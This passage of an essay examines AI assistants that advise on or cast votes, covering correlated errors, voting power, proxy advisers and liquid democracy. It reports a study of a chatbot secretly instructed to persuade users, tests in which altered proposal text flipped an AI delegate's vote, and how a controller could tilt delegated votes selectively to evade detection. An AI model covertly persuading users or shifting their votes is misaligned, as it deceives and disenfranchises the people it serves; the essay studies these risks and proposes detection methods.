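Estlund's point about when to disagree is still useful, because the majority can be right without full independence. When the assistant is wrong in the city, the independent voters supply 330,000 correct votes, and a majority needs more than 500,000. Followers who notice the mistake could supply the remaining 170,000. The city would still choose the safer design if slightly more than 42.5% of all followers rejected the assistant's answer whenever it was wrong. This seems achievable if followers read the reasoning and know the streets, but it is impossible if they have told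 the assistant to vote without asking them.

### Were voters ever independent?

Real voters are not independent like the million in the example, because they read the same newspapers, learn the same things at school and make many of the same mistakes. The annotators in Kohli's study were not independent either. Their effective number ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison is imperfect because the annotators' own majority defined the right answer.

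Dietrich and Spiekermann revise the theorem in response to this reply. In their version, voters are independent only once we account for everything that influences them in common, such as the available evidence. On some questions this evidence is misleading, and most voters get the answer wrong. If voters are still more often competent than incompetent, larger groups remain more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability approaches a limit below 100%. That limit is the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way.

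This can reverse the conclusion about the city. Suppose the public evidence is good on 70% of questions like this one, and voters are right 55% of the time on those questions. On the other 30% the evidence is misleading, perhaps because a frightening but unusual crash has been in the news, and voters are right 45% of the time. Without an assistant, the majority is right on 70% of questions. If 40% of voters follow an assistant that is right 80% of the time, the majority is right on 80% of questions, so both the assistant's followers and the majority are right more often than before.

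So the reply succeeds if voters were already making shared mistakes more often than the assistant does. This is harder to judge because the assistant may have learned from the same news coverage as the voters. An assistant that scores 80% on ordinary test questions could be much less accurate on questions where the public evidence misleads people.

A related reply is that one good source can beat many poor ones, which is clearly true when the group is small. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, a club of 15 independent members who are each right 55% of the time would do better to ask it than to vote, because their majority is right only about 65% of the time. It takes about 70 such members for the majority to match the assistant. Larger groups do better on their own, provided that their members are independent. Real groups may need to be much larger to catch up, or may never do so.

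### The debate about algorithmic monoculture

Researchers have had a similar debate about *algorithmic monoculture*, in which everyone who makes a certain kind of decision uses the same algorithm. In an influential 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, two firms hire one candidate each, one after the other. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own method or by a more accurate shared algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that each firm can be better off using the shared algorithm, whatever the other firm does, even though the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had used their own methods. This can happen because a separate ranking would give the second firm new information, which it doesn't get by reusing the first firm's ranking.

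The city's voters are in a similar position. Each becomes more accurate by following the assistant, and no single voter could restore the majority's accuracy by going back to their own judgement. A warning that the assistant makes mistakes wouldn't give them much reason to stop using it, since they make more mistakes without it.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Raghavan co-wrote both papers. They reject the popular objection that a shared hiring algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be without work whether firms use one algorithm or many. They take the argument about lost information more seriously but offer three replies to it.

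They point out that separate decision-makers make correlated errors too. For example, hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent, and different algorithms often learn from overlapping data. This is the same reply as the one about human voters, and it holds to the extent that the alternatives to a shared assistant already share its mistakes.

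They next reply that firms have a reason to look for information the shared algorithm lacks, because they can profit from hiring good people everyone else has overlooked. They cite a result that, when firms can choose their own methods, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. This seems much less reassuring for a public vote. A resident who spends an evening studying accident records does all the work but gets almost none of the benefit, since one vote in a million will hardly ever change the result.

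A single algorithm could combine the information held by many separate ones. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates and found that a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' separate estimates did best. Separate algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that collecting and combining so many estimates may be too expensive. Today's assistants do not normally pool information this way for their principals, since each copy works from its own conversation. An assistant would have a much better claim to replace residents' separate judgements if it pooled their reports of blind corners and dangerous crossings, with their permission.

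Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection may instead be about *exploration*, which means trying uncertain options to learn about them. If a good option does badly at first by chance and everyone sees the same results, nobody has a reason to try it again. People who rely on separate information may keep trying it and discover the mistake. If assistants in every city recommended against cycle lanes after a few bad trials, there would be little new evidence to correct them. A shared algorithm could deliberately explore, but each city would then take a risk partly for the benefit of others, and few people want their own assistant to take such risks.

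Using several models instead of one helps only if they don't fail together. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether one set of data can produce several accurate models that rarely all make the same mistake. It can when the mistakes come from chance in training, because training again may give a different answer. But if the data contain no examples of some group, every model may be wrong about that group, and only more data will help. If accident records leave out collisions that cyclists never reported to the police, every model trained on them may underestimate the danger to cyclists.

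### When agreement depends on the answer

An average correlation can also hide that models agree more when one answer is true than when the other is. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) study committees that accept or reject proposals, and they let the correlation differ between good and bad proposals.

Suppose five assistants each approve a safe street design 80% of the time and an unsafe one 25% of the time. One approval is then 3.2 times as likely for a safe design as for an unsafe one. If the assistants are independent, approval by all five is more than 300 times as likely for a safe design. But suppose each assistant's approval rates stay the same, and unsafe designs are approved only when a misleading report fools all five, while mistaken objections to safe designs are independent. All five then approve a safe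 design 33% of the time and an unsafe one 25% of the time, a ratio of only 1.3. This makes unanimous approval weaker evidence of safety than one assistant's approval considered alone. Four approvals and one objection would be much stronger evidence, because that pattern never occurs with an unsafe design.

Li and Hai found a good deal of correlation between the votes of AI models. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and common misconceptions. They measured the correlation between the hidden scores assumed to lie behind the votes, which is higher than the correlation between the votes themselves. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. With a correlation of 0.6, even an infinitely large committee of agents that are each right 80% of the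 time would be wrong about 14% of the time. When the same model answered repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00, so asking one assistant three times added almost nothing.

The two averages were close, but the difference was larger for some pairs of models. Taking the correlations into account changed the best number of approvals to require in about 41% of cases, but improved results only modestly. More than four fifths of the gain over simple majority voting came from allowing for the difference in harm between accepting a bad proposal and rejecting a good one.

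### Questions without a right answer

Jury theorems apply only if a correct answer exists before anyone votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann think this condition can hold in politics as well as in science and court cases, since there may be facts about what is good for a society. They think the difficulty in politics is often that the question is ambiguous. An election might ask who would best serve the public or who would best satisfy what citizens want, and the right answers could be different candidates.

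The vote on the streets is ambiguous in the same way. It depends partly on how many accidents each design will cause, which is a matter of fact, and partly on how much convenience is worth giving up to prevent one accident, which isn't a matter of fact in the same sense. A resident who can't walk far from a parked car and a teenager who cycles to school may agree on every forecast and still want different designs, without either being mistaken.

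The effective number is not a good reason to discount votes of this kind. Suppose that 300,000 residents want to keep the parking because they all read the same leaflet. Their votes may provide little more evidence about accidents than the leaflet does, but they still express what 300,000 people want, and an official who counted them as a handful would be ignoring nearly all of those people.

An assistant errs here when it casts a vote that its principal would not have chosen, as with the 100,000 default votes for parking that went against their principals' wishes. Condorcet's theorem does not help with such errors, because adding another million voters with the same default would only add more errors in the same direction.

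## How much power over a result does a shared assistant give, and to whom?

An assistant that carries out the wishes of all its 400,000 users in the city has no power over the result, because the votes change only when the users change their minds. An assistant has power only over the votes that it, or someone who controls it, can switch from one design to the other. These votes may be few, so its power over the result depends largely on how often a few thousand votes decide one.

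### Decisive votes

A vote is *decisive* if changing it would change the result. The same goes for a *bloc*, a group of votes that all go the same way. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines a voter's power by the difference the vote makes to the outcome:

power = (chance that A wins if the voter chooses A) − (chance that A wins if the voter chooses B)

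Someone whose vote never matters has a power of 0, and someone who settles every result alone has a power of 1.

Measuring power over a result requires an assumption about how everyone else votes. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose in 1946 and the American lawyer John Banzhaf in 1965 both assumed that every other voter decides by tossing a fair coin. Political scientists call the resulting measure the Banzhaf index.

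A bloc's power on this index need not be proportional to its votes. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives the example of four blocs with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, where 15 votes are needed to win. Any two of the three larger blocs can win together, and the bloc of 2 can never change the result. The bloc of 6 is therefore as powerful as the bloc of 12, and each is decisive half the time. If four companies' assistants each cast all their own users' votes as a bloc, a company with half as many users as the market leader could have as much power.

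A small bloc can also be very powerful when nobody else votes as a bloc. Suppose that 2,000 of a million voters form a bloc and the other 998,000 vote by tossing coins. The margin among those 998,000 is typically about 1,000 votes, and it is below 2,000 about 95% of the time. Whenever it is, the bloc decides the result, so on this model someone who controlled 0.2% of the votes would nearly always get their way.

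### Real voters are not coins

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi checked the coin model against real elections. Under that model, the typical winning margin, as a percentage of the vote, is proportional to the number of voters raised to the power −0.5, so large electorates should produce much closer results than small ones. In US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, compared state by state, the exponent was −0.16. It was also closer to 0 than to −0.5 in elections to American legislatures and in national elections in Europe.

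Events such as a recession or a scandal move many voters at once, so people's votes are not independent. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000. If everyone had voted independently, California's result should have varied about a sixth as much as Vermont's, but it varied almost as much. Gelman and colleagues removed the national swings from the data, then removed the regional swings by shuffling congressional districts between states. After that, the coin model, which treats each vote as an independent coin flip, fitted almost perfectly. The variation in results was proportional to the number of voters raised to the power −0.494, and the model predicts −0.5.

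Suppose A's share of the vote in the city normally varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points, so that it falls between 47% and 53% about two times in three. If the assistant moves 1 in 100 of its 400,000 users from B to A, those 4,000 people raise A's share of the million votes by 0.4 points. This changes the winner only if A would otherwise have received between 49.6% and 50%, which happens about 5% of the time.

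| In an electorate of a million | If voters toss coins | If the result swings by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| One vote is decisive | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 75,000 |
| A bloc of 2,000 is decisive | 95% | 2.7% |
| Moving 4,000 voters from B to A changes the winner | 50% | 5% |

The 50% in the last row is the maximum possible, since A would have won the other half of the votes anyway.

The two models differ so much because they make different assumptions about how close a result normally is. In a million coin tosses, the share of heads typically varies by only 0.05 points, so a shift of 0.4 points is large by comparison, but it is small if the share typically swings by 3 points. With 3-point swings, a million votes vary about as much as 280 independent ones, and 280 is called the *effective number* of votes. The models would give roughly the same answer for a club of 280 members, where coin tosses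 alone would produce a standard deviation of 3 points, but they differ by a factor of 60 for a city of a million.

Power indexes depend on a statistical model of how people vote, as Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) point out in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*. Defenders of the coin model use it to compare voting rules before anyone knows what the votes will be about. They argue that each voter is free to choose either way, so every combination of votes should count equally. The model may also be a fair approximation in a small organisation whose members decide separately. For a public vote, or any large organisation with a record of past results, the swings in that record are a much better guide. A widely used assistant is a new source of swings, so the coin model fits less well as more people rely on one.

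Shared assistants can have considerable power even in large electorates. In the original city example, the default cast 100,000 votes for A against the wishes of the people concerned. This shifted the result by 10 points, more than three times the normal swing, so A would win practically every time.

### Who could steer a shared assistant

The *provider* has the widest reach, because it can change the model's training, defaults or standing instructions for every user at once. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed immediately, but they might not notice a slight change in how an assistant weighs traffic speed against safety. Some providers publish the principles their models should follow, but Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford,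 argues in Gilson (2026), *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, that such a document is a weak safeguard if the company can change it whenever it wants. Even AI Frontiers, which is hopeful about AI proxies, accepts that they won't work if they lean towards the views of the corporation that built them.

Outsiders could detect an update that changed an assistant's political leaning by asking it the same questions every week on behalf of the same invented principals. If the answers shift on one day while the principals' instructions stay the same, the cause is probably a central change to the assistant. This method can't detect a tilt that was there from the start. Detecting that requires comparing the assistant's choices with what its real principals would have chosen.

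A *business that configures the assistant* has power over its own customers. A bank or a membership organisation can rent a model and write the instructions it follows. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall instructed one of Anthropic's models to apply the principles of ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, and tested it on 35 real shareholder proposals. Its answers matched ISS's positions on more than 90% of them. But small changes to the instructions, such as stressing "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed the rate of agreement. Few customers would think to object to either phrase, because both sound harmless.

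Voting advice websites have similar weak points. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on the Swiss site Smartvote, where the designers choose how to measure the distance between a voter and a candidate, and the question writers choose which disagreements count. Seemingly small choices like these can substantially change the recommendations. If an assistant votes differently from other products that run on the same model, even though their principals gave the same information, its configuration is the likely cause.

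A *government* can order a change for everybody in its territory. In March 2026, Brazil's electoral court barred chatbots from recommending, ranking or giving opinions on candidates, even when a user asked. The court wanted to reduce chatbots' influence, but another government could use the same authority to increase it. Getting companies to obey is harder. The rule set no specific penalties. When AFP reporters tested ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini weeks later, all three still ranked candidates, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). A week before the October vote, The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) described chatbots that picked a candidate after first declining to.

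Anyone can check whether assistants follow a published order, but somebody has to run the checks. Nascimento (2026), in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026*, complained that Brazil had the rule but no public tests of compliance. A secret order would show up as a change in several companies' assistants at about the same time, in one country but not in its neighbours.

*People who write the proposals* can influence an assistant without any access to it, because the assistant reads what they write. Hall tested this on his own delegate. He worked with Claude to describe his views on how companies should be run, then gave the delegate a contentious proposal asking Microsoft to report on the human rights risks of its AI systems. The delegate advised him to vote no, for reasons he recognised as his own. Hall then altered the proposal's text without changing the report it requested. His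 views were also unchanged, but the delegate now advised him to vote yes. He concluded that it had treated false statements about who supported the proposal as true.

The version that followed ISS's principles was harder to sway, but Hall added a passage to another proposal and reversed its advice on how to vote. This was one person's informal test of a few proposals, and he notes that newer models often detect the kind of tampering he used. A human reader might also notice a strange passage in a real shareholder proposal. The test shows that a delegate can represent someone well and still be easy to mislead, but not how often such tampering would work in a real vote.

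Less obvious changes in wording may matter more in the long run. Hall imagines three AI systems that together control 80% of shareholders' votes. A company that wanted to defeat a proposal could then study three models instead of persuading millions of shareholders. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) predicts that AI will reward tactics designed for models to read, and urges companies and activist investors to take AI as seriously as they take human advisers. Authors have always chosen their words to please their readers, but different readers respond to different words. When one model reads for everyone, a phrase that persuades it can affect everyone's vote. To find out whether wording is deciding votes, a tester can rewrite a proposal several ways without changing what it would do, and see whether the assistant's vote changes.

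Sometimes nobody directs an assistant's influence over a result. The Japanese experiment that Stanford FSI described, in which rival models all favoured the Communist Party, seems to be an example. Miyazaki and Hall, who ran it, point out that major Japanese news outlets block the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, while the party runs a newspaper that is free to read. According to Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, this newspaper resembles an ordinary one, with daily reports on parliament and the cost of living, and the models often wrongly treated it as independent journalism. When the voter profiles included no policy views, the models showed no uniform lean to the left. The party benefited, but there is no sign that it planned this, and the news outlets may have unintentionally given up some influence over voters.

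An accidental tilt like this one should appear in rival assistants that use the same sources, and it should shrink when a tester gives them other sources. It need not have begun on a particular date. Some regularities have no obvious political meaning. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, reports a survey by the Brazilian research institution FGV of chatbot answers that mentioned both President Lula and his rival Flávio Bolsonaro. Lula came first in 98.7% of them, perhaps because he is the sitting president. Caparroz does not treat this order as a sign of political preference.

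If a provider learns that its assistant accidentally favours one party and decides to leave it that way, the bias becomes the provider's choice, even though the assistant's behaviour hasn't changed.

### Casting votes and changing minds

Most research on AI and elections concerns persuasion, where the assistant has to change what people think before it can affect how they vote. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether an assistant can do this secretly in ordinary use, which was largely unknown before. The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks of normal use, some participants got a version with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to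 everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Others kept the normal chatbot for the next eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers also counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes vote in an imaginary referendum. The covert arguments shifted the yes vote by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The 1-point estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

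The chatbot secretly instructed to persuade people about basic income raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to influence never saw it mentioned. This happened although the researchers had chosen a topic related to jobs and money, and later added economic news and suggested questions to give the chatbot more chances to bring it up. Even among people who received the arguments because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation.

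An assistant that casts votes doesn't have to wait for someone to mention parking and then persuade them. In the city, a central change that switched one delegated vote in twenty moved 20,000 votes, or 2 points of the total. With normal swings of 3 points, that would change the winner about a quarter of the time.

Persuasion can reach voters even in public elections, where people can't delegate their votes to an assistant. Its effect on the result is harder to calculate, because people who change their answer in a survey may not vote, or may hear the other side's case before election day. The effect can also fade. In a separate test within the same study, a chatbot that presented social media favourably moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, but only 0.101 remained three weeks later. Velez and colleagues measured the 21-point shift immediately after the conversation, and they expect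 smaller covert effects on more polarised issues and in prominent elections.

### Small effects in the same direction

One percentage point is also the size of the shift in the city, where the assistant moved 1 in 100 of its users. If 40% of voters use the assistant and covert argument moves 1% of them towards A, A gains 0.4 points and the winner changes about 5% of the time. At 3.7%, the upper end of the confidence interval, A gains about 1.5 points and the winner changes about 19% of the time.

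This calculation assumes that the assistant pushes everyone the same way, but in the experiment it argued against each participant's own view, so supporters and opponents of basic income moved in opposite directions. Across a whole electorate, much of this movement would cancel out. A provider that wanted to change a result would have to push every user the same way. If the assistant instead moved 4,000 people in random directions, the typical net gain for one side would be only about 60 people.

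Campaigners also try to push everyone the same way, but each reaches few people, and the other side has campaigners too. An assistant can push the same way wherever people use it. If it moved the result by 0.4 points towards cycle lanes in 100 cities, each as evenly balanced as this one, about five would change their choice of design, all in favour of cycle lanes.

### Rivals, departing users and safe margins

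Competition between assistants reduces this power if their tilts differ. Suppose 300,000 of the city's 400,000 users use an assistant that moves 1 in 100 of them towards A, and the other 100,000 use another company's assistant, which moves 1 in 100 towards B. The net shift falls from 4,000 voters to 2,000, and the chance of changing the winner falls from about 5% to 2.7%. If both assistants had the same number of users, the effects would cancel.

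They might not cancel exactly in practice, because some models are more persuasive than others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four companies in experiments with 19,145 people and found clear differences, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive. The Japanese experiment is a more serious problem for this argument, because the rival companies' models all leaned the same way.

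Users can also leave an assistant that they think is biased. Participants in the covert persuasion experiment came to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased, and their willingness to keep using it fell by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They used it just as much during the study, but the researchers were paying them to hold at least ten conversations a week, so this is weak evidence of what customers would do. Switching may not be difficult, since participants who already used another assistant could ask it to summarize their preferences for the new chatbot.

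The threat of losing customers probably discourages blatant manipulation more than subtle manipulation. A provider that wanted a larger effect from persuasion would have to make its assistant raise politics more often or argue harder, and more people would notice. Manipulation is harder to notice when the assistant casts votes. If it changes the votes of 1 user in 100, the other 99 would find nothing wrong in their own records.

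Most important, many contests are not close. If A's expected share in the city were 45% instead of 50%, with the same uncertainty, a gain of 0.4 points would change the winner only about 1.5% of the time. With an expected share of 40%, it would change the winner in about one in 4,000 contests. Wide margins protect against accidental tilts more than deliberate ones, because someone who controls an assistant can read the polls and interfere only where the result is in doubt. Interfering selectively also leaves fewer altered answers for anyone to find.

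## What happened when people handed their votes to a few delegates?

Investors, members of a German political party and Australian voters handed large numbers of votes to a few delegates before AI assistants existed. Some of these delegates could have overruled the majority but rarely did. Others traded the votes they held for seats in parliament.

### Why investors outsource their votes

A share in a company usually carries a vote on questions such as who sits on the board and how much the chief executive earns. In the United States, most of these votes belong to institutions that invest other people's savings, such as pension funds and mutual funds. *The Big Thumb on the Scale* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) reports that institutions owned 70% of the shares in public companies and voted 91% of them, while individual investors owned 30% and voted 29% of theirs.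 Institutions therefore cast about 88% of the votes.

A large fund faces thousands of proposals a year, and studying any one of them rarely earns it money. For a fee, *proxy advisers* research each proposal, recommend how to vote, and can handle the voting as well. The largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), has more than 1,500 institutional clients, which vote at 50,000 meetings around the world, according to *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (2026). The US Justice Department says ISS and its main rival, Glass Lewis, together hold more than 90% of the market.

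Regulators helped create this market. Brian Daly, head of the investment management division at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described how in a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*. In 1988 the Department of Labor said that pension managers' duty to their clients included voting the clients' shares. The SEC included the same idea in a 2003 rule, and most investment managers came to believe they had to vote on everything. SEC staff also indicated, in letters they have since withdrawn, that managers could avoid their own conflicts of interest by outsourcing votes to an adviser.

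Many fund managers now use an adviser's recommendations as their default voting instructions. They can override the default, but Daly says overriding a default takes effort in any setting. Some funds that pick shares by formula don't need a say in how companies are run, but they still vote the adviser's defaults because it seems safer than not voting.

Default recommendations vary by client. Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026), in *Custom Proxy Voting Advice*, found that 80% of funds receive customised recommendations. These differ from the adviser's standard ones on more than 20% of ballots, according to ECGI's *Custom Proxy Advice and the Architecture of Shareholder Voice*. A fund that has given its instructions once can save its attention for the votes it cares about. One adviser can therefore serve clients with different preferences, provided they state them.

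### How far ISS moves votes

Support for a proposal usually falls when ISS opposes it, but that doesn't show that ISS caused the fall. If a failing chief executive gets a large pay rise, ISS and the shareholders may both object for the same reason. Choi, Fisch and Kahan (2010), in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, tried to separate influence from agreement by accounting for the facts about each company that matter to investors. They estimated that an ISS recommendation shifts 6% to 10% of votes, and that much of this influence comes from gathering information its clients would want anyway.

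*The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Shen, 2016) found a larger effect by using an arbitrary cutoff. In 2010 and 2011, ISS examined a company's pay practices closely only if its returns to shareholders were below the median for its industry. Companies just below the median were much like those just above it, but ISS opposed the pay of 25% of them instead of 10%. Malenko and Shen divided the drop in shareholder support at the cutoff by this difference in ISS opposition, and estimated that a negative recommendation reduces support by 25 percentage points.

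This estimate strictly applies only to pay votes in those two years at companies near the cutoff, although simpler comparisons gave similar figures for other companies and later years. The effect was stronger at companies where more of the shareholders were institutions with small or short-lived holdings. Such institutions have little reason to do their own research. Larcker and Tayan (2024) cite evidence that ISS's opposition is associated with a 51% difference in support among institutions and a 2% difference among individual investors. Individuals rarely see ISS's reports, so this gap is consistent with the advice itself influencing votes, but institutions may also judge companies by different standards than individuals do.

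These pay votes are advisory, and companies seldom lose them. But Malenko and Shen note that companies tend to change how they pay executives once more than 20% of votes go against the company. An adviser that moves a quarter of the votes can therefore lead a company to change executive pay even if the company still wins the vote.

Votes that merely agree with ISS's advice are easily mistaken for votes it influenced. In *Staying Alive*, Carter, Carlock and colleagues (2026) studied meetings of large US companies in the first half of 2026. Pay proposals that ISS opposed received 28 points less support than those it backed, up from 26 points in 2025, and Carter and colleagues conclude that its influence has not waned. But ISS also opposed fewer pay proposals than the year before. If it dropped its objections in borderline cases, the proposals it still opposed would be less popular on average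 even if nobody followed its advice. ISS supported shareholder proposals about how companies are governed more freely than before, and the gap for those proposals shrank from 35 points to 23.

### The backlash of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, President Trump ordered several agencies to act against proxy advisers. In the order, *Protecting American Investors from Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors*, he accuses ISS and Glass Lewis of promoting diversity and environmental policies instead of considering only investors' returns. He also asks the SEC to analyse whether investment managers who follow the same adviser could form a *group* under securities law. Investors who act together to hold or vote shares must disclose their combined stake once it passes 5% of a company. Managers who share an adviser may vote alike without speaking to each other, so the SEC would have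 to decide when following the same advice counts as acting together.

Florida, Texas, Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia had sued ISS by August 2026, but no court had yet ruled on the allegations, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026). Missouri followed in November, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Hanaway sues ISS, claims it's secretly pushing ESG agenda*. In August the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter that said it did not intend to challenge ISS. The department cited market concentration as one reason, but added that there is nothing inherently wrong with proxy advice or with following it.

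The advisers have won some important cases. In July 2025 a federal appeals court held that voting advice is not "solicitation" under securities law, which may limit the SEC's power over it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proxy Advisor Regulation*. A month later a judge stopped the Texas attorney general from enforcing a new disclosure law against ISS and Glass Lewis while their lawsuits went ahead (Gibson Dunn, *Texas Court Blocks Enforcement of New Texas Proxy Advisor Law*, 2025). Ballotpedia reports that federal courts blocked similar laws in Kansas and Indiana in June 2026 because they violated the right to free speech. American rules on voting advice from AI assistants could face the same objection.

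ISS is also resisting an SEC subpoena for millions of lines of data on how its clients voted. ISS STOXX's *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (2026) calls the subpoena unconstitutional. The judge seemed reluctant to block it, according to Law360's *Judge Seems Unswayed By Fears SEC Seeks 'Enemies List'*. A regulator can't measure how many votes follow one adviser without such records, but clients may have good reasons to keep them from the government.

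Under this pressure, Glass Lewis has announced it will stop issuing a standard set of recommendations, as Mondaq's *Glass Lewis Announces End to Benchmark Recommendations* reports. Most of the political anger is about what the two firms recommended, so it is hard to know how much opposition their market share alone would have provoked.

### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

In January 2026, news broke that JPMorgan's asset management business was replacing proxy advisers with its own AI system for votes at US companies. The system, Proxy IQ, manages the voting, analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, and makes recommendations to portfolio managers (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026, *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*). ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* reports that the system runs on the bank's existing investment data platform and that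 the business manages more than $4.5 trillion in assets. A spokesperson told Banking Dive that the switch would be complete by the end of March.

Carter and colleagues report that Wells Fargo has also adopted an AI voting tool. Neither bank's move obviously reduced ISS's apparent influence in 2026, though two institutions could hardly shift a market-wide average. JPMorgan disclosed little about Proxy IQ's design at the launch, as Free Systems complained. It is still unclear what principles the system applies and how often managers overrule it. American mutual funds must publish their votes every year, so outsiders can compare the votes of JPMorgan's funds with those funds' past votes and with ISS's recommendations, but they can't see which votes Proxy IQ recommended and which a manager changed.

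Proxy IQ doesn't give JPMorgan more votes, because the bank already voted these shares. It replaces an adviser that rivals also use with an in-house one, which could make votes across the industry less alike. That benefit would shrink if other managers built similar tools on the same model, or if they all copied ISS's principles. Andrew Hall successfully copied those principles when he tested his own delegate.

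Daly welcomes AI as a cheap way to check hundreds of proposals against a manager's stated values, as long as people review the output. He also suggests that if a manager's votes on non-routine matters are almost identical to a human adviser's standard positions, clients might ask what the manager's own judgement adds. This warning sign would work equally well for AI advisers.

### AI representatives for small investors

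Most people who invest through a fund have no say in how it votes. Some large fund companies now let investors choose from a short menu of voting policies, but only 2% of those eligible joined Vanguard's pilot. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor an AI representative instead. It would learn the investor's views from questions and past choices, then estimate how they would vote on each proposal. The fund would add up the estimates:

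support = Σ vᵢπᵢ

Here vᵢ is investor i's share of the money in the fund, and πᵢ is the estimated probability that they would vote yes. Suppose three investors own 50%, 30% and 20% of a fund, and their estimated chances of voting yes are 60%, 60% and 20%. Estimated support is then 30% + 18% + 4%, or 52%. Fulay and colleagues would also allow a fund to round each probability to yes or no before adding up, which raises support to 80%. A fund that splits its votes in proportion to its investors' views would then cast 80% of them as yes instead of 52%.

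In a more ambitious version of the proposal, the representative predicts how an investor would vote after studying the question properly. This would make it less like a delegate and more like a trustee, and its predictions would be hard to check. For the simpler version, Fulay and colleagues suggest comparing predictions with investors' real votes. The Stanford class ran a small test of much the same idea and got mediocre results, with agents matching their students 62% of the time.

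Fulay and colleagues also recognise that representatives may be less accurate for some groups than for others, and that investors may disengage altogether. The 2% take-up makes the second concern more pressing, because people who wouldn't pick a policy from a short menu may not spend an hour teaching a model their views. If they don't, the model would have to guess.

### Liquid democracy

*Liquid democracy* lets each person vote directly or pass their vote to anyone they trust, who can pass it on. If Ana delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Chloe, Chloe casts three votes. Ana can take her vote back at any time. Unlike a fund's investors, she can delegate to anybody, so in principle there could be as many delegates as areas of expertise.

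Delegated votes tend to concentrate among a few people. In 2010 Germany's Pirate Party began using liquid democracy nationally to develop its policies, through a website called LiquidFeedback. Martin Haase, a linguistics professor who held no leading party office, became one of the party's most powerful members by attracting well over a hundred delegations. Christoph Kling and colleagues analysed the platform's records in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015). They found that such "super-voters" had a great deal of theoretical power but rarely used it to overturn the result, and often voted with the majority.

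Studies have found a similar pattern in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which manage shared money or software through votes recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Members normally have one vote for each token they own, and many DAOs let them delegate these votes. Robin Fritsch, Marino Müller and Roger Wattenhofer (2022), in *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*, studied three prominent DAOs and found that a small number of accounts held most of the voting power. These accounts, too, rarely overturned what the other voters wanted. Hall (2025), in *Liquid Democracy*, lists low participation and weak incentives to take part among the other problems of delegated voting, though he also sees promise in it.

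Powerful delegates' record of agreeing with the majority is reassuring up to a point. A delegate who knows that people can withdraw their votes has a reason not to defy them. But powerful delegates may also agree with the majority because their popular views attracted the delegations, or because other members followed their lead. As with ISS, a record of agreement doesn't show how much influence someone had. It is also weak evidence of how a delegate would act on the rare vote they have a strong interest in winning.

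### When delegation beats direct voting

On questions with a right answer, delegating to better-informed people has the same drawback as following a shared assistant, in that fewer separate judgements go into the result. Suppose everyone judges independently, and 1,001 people who are each right 55% of the time can delegate to experts who are each right 70% of the time.

| Who decides | Chance that the majority is right |
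|---|---|
| All 1,001 people vote directly | 99.9% |
| 91 experts with 11 votes each | more than 99.99% |
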